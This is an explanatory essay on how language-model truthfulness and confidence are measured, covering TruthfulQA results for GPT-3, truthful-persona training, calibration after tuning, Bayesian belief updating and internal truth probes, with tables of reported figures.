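*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter. The table shows how people judged GPT-3's answers. "No comment" counts as true but uninformative. The default prompt contained ordinary trivia questions, the helpful prompt encouraged more truthful answers, and the harmful prompt encouraged less truthful ones.

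| GPT-3 version and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| 175 billion, chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| 175 billion, helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

Larger versions gave fewer true answers, as you would expect if they were better at predicting what people write. However, the small version avoided the question more often, and the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall as the models got larger. The researchers also kept many questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, so its score of 20% doesn't show how often it repeats myths in general.

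Two further tests suggest that the misconceptions themselves caused many of the errors. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. When they paraphrased the original questions, the scores hardly changed. A false answer learned from people can therefore stay the same when the question is reworded, and a paraphrase check won't expose it.

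These results are from 2021. Scores on a multiple-choice version soon began to rise again with model size among the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's 2022 models could be well calibrated on these questions when the prompt listed the answer options. A model can evidently have information that contradicts a myth it would repeat in free text.

A model's answer may also depend on who seems to be speaking. In *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, skybrian (2020) compares GPT-3 to a library, which can hold two books that contradict each other without believing either. If school science books and flat-earth rants differ in style, GPT-3 might seem to believe in a round earth when writing in one style and a flat earth in the other. Readers objected that people contradict themselves too, and skybrian replied that people often notice their confusion and ask about it. Another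 reader pointed out that the claim about style could be tested.

TruthfulQA's prompts provide a rough test. Switching GPT-3 from the harmful to the helpful prompt raised its share of true answers from 12.5% to 58.1%, but most of the gain came from noncommittal answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 10.9% to 21.4%. The prompt affected how often GPT-3 asserted falsehoods more than how often it supplied the facts.

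Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how a model could learn to tell true statements from false ones without anyone labelling its training text. Reliable sources tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that predicts text well may learn to recognise this kind of speaker, which the researchers call a truthful persona, and continue the text as that speaker would.

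Researchers trained Alpaca, a small tuned model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before the training and 58% after. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the figure rose only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error. The model may also have partly learned to say "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption.

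In a second experiment, the researchers trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors, some of whom used the wrong meaning for each operator at least 80% of the time. When the reliable authors formed a recognisable group, a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be true. Prediction was harder when different authors were reliable about different operators. This supports the idea that a model can learn about truth by learning who tends to be truthful, at least in a toy setting.

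If a base model answers by predicting what a particular speaker would say, the probability it gives "True" depends partly on who that speaker seems to be. One can test this by placing the same claim in an encyclopedia entry and in a conspiracy forum, then asking for a verdict each time. If "True" gets 20% in one and 70% in the other, neither figure is simply the model's confidence in the claim.

### What "yes" means after tuning

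A base model predicts whether someone would write "yes", while a tuned model has learned to write whatever earns a high reward. In an online exchange about RLHF and calibration, one participant argued that the probability of saying "yes" is therefore no longer the probability that the answer is yes. A model forced to choose will give the more likely answer every time. The other participant replied that "yes" should be the best answer to a plain factual question only when it is correct, so a good reward and enough varied training should make the two probabilities match again.

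The reply is right about which answer the model should favour, but a reward based only on facts isn't enough to preserve the percentage. As shown earlier, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones depends only on accuracy, yet it pushes a 70% reading towards 100%. The two probabilities agree only if the reward is a proper scoring rule applied to the probability of "yes".

Such a reward could even give a better reading of confidence than a base model does. Log loss on ordinary text trains a model to predict what writers say, including myths, while log loss on checked answers trains it to predict the truth, so the reading would no longer depend on how reliable the writers are. After ordinary tuning, refitting the temperature often recovers a usable percentage, but that percentage gets its meaning from the test statements rather than from the training.

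### Revising confidence when evidence arrives

A belief should also respond to evidence. The standard rule, from Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a claim starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5, and the evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 6 and the confidence rises to 86%.

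Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follow some consequences of this rule. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. The researchers asked the models science, trivia and mathematics questions with and without a supporting text, and with altered versions of that text. One question asked which part of an animal cell converts food into energy. The supporting text named mitochondria, and the conflicting version named chloroplasts.

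The researchers measured confidence using stated percentages, token probabilities and repeated sampling. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence and accuracy on 200 science questions.

| Text supplied | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the supporting text | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Supporting text plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
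| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Text belonging to another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Conflicting text | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Supporting text raised both models' confidence under all three measures. Irrelevant text lowered stated confidence and token probability, though it should have had no effect. The drop was smaller when the text came from an entirely different field. Conflicting text significantly lowered only GPT-4o's stated percentages. Stated percentages rose with stronger evidence, but token probabilities did not rise when the evidence was more detailed or came from a more reputable source.

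However, the test of conflicting evidence has a weakness, because the researchers averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change. If a model switches from mitochondria to chloroplasts and gives 80% confidence in the new answer, its confidence in mitochondria may have fallen a great deal, as Bayes' theorem requires. A true-or-false question avoids this problem by keeping the claim fixed. Kim and colleagues say that their results don't settle whether language models have beliefs.

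Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, kept the alternatives fixed and used base models. For one text ending with "My favourite author is", they compared the probabilities of Shakespeare and Jane Austen before and after adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how probable that sentence was for a fan of each author, which gives the model's own likelihood ratio. Across 6,460 comparisons, they correlated the change in log-odds that Bayes' theorem requires with the change that occurred.

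The correlation rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. But every model changed its probabilities too little. In that Qwen model, the log-odds moved about 0.48 times as far as the theorem required, so the claim at 60% in the example above would rise to only 74% instead of 86%. The researchers don't know why. They also caution that token probabilities may not match whatever beliefs guide a model's actions. The evidence in the example also concerns an imagined speaker's tastes, which a text predictor would have to track anyway.

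Newer models still depart from Bayes' theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) had models update their probabilities after each of a series of experiments and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. The models' probabilities were far off after only a few experiments. Letting the models reason first greatly reduced the error in all three models tested. Their reasoning applied the theorem correctly, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Reading the probability from a single next token gives the model no chance to reason first, so it may understate how well the model can weigh evidence.

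### Truth signals inside the model

If a model's internal activity separates true from false better than its outputs do, reading only the outputs misses some of its information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions such as who made a product or wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired each correct answer with each incorrect one. They scored each measure by the share of pairs in which it ranked the correct answer higher.

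P(True) beat the probability of writing the answer for every model and type of question, which favours the true-or-false format. A probe scored on average 40% higher than the best measure based on token probabilities (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", while the probe gave them 0.47 and 0.07. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. In 9% of the study's questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it.

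The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues points to a simpler problem. Their smallest model answered "YES" every time, even though its logits contained most of the information that the probe found.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO logit gap | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
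| Correct after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The small model's logits were so biased towards "YES" that it gave that answer even for invalid conclusions. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The "N/A" correction described earlier reached only 56%. The 8-billion-parameter model instead gave neither answer word in 113 of its 1,200 replies.

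Tuning didn't create the bias, since the small base model had it too. Lettered answers could cause a worse problem than bias, because the logits could rank almost every pair backwards. This happened with the 4-billion-parameter model, which had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of the options when "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" meant that it didn't.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This fits their own task, but a shifted threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The results may differ because recalling obscure facts is unlike checking a short argument. The probe also had an advantage over P(True) because it was trained on questions with known answers. Even when a probe finds information in a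 model, the model may not use that information when it answers.

### What a reading can support

A single reading supports only a claim about that prompt. GPT-3 assigned 86% of the probability to "false" after the polar-bear passage, and the figure might reflect the facts, its silly tone or a general preference for "false".

If a few hundred readings are well calibrated, one can treat a 70% reading on a new statement as roughly a 70% chance that it is true, as long as the new statements are of the same kind, use the same prompt and include a similar share of true ones. This doesn't require the model to believe anything, since a table of past frequencies can also be calibrated.

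If the readings also agree across paraphrases, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to about 100%, the readings depend more on the claim than on its wording. It is then reasonable to call them the model's confidence in the claim, as *BASIL* uses the term. But a model that consistently endorses a myth passes both checks. It can also pass the calibration test if myths are rare in the test set, so myths need a separate test.

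A stronger claim would need evidence that the model's confidence fits with its other answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates how well grounded a belief is by checking whether the model also answers questions about related facts correctly and consistently. In the polar bear example, one could ask the model whether polar bears hunt seals, whether they depend on sea ice and whether Hawaii has any wild bears.
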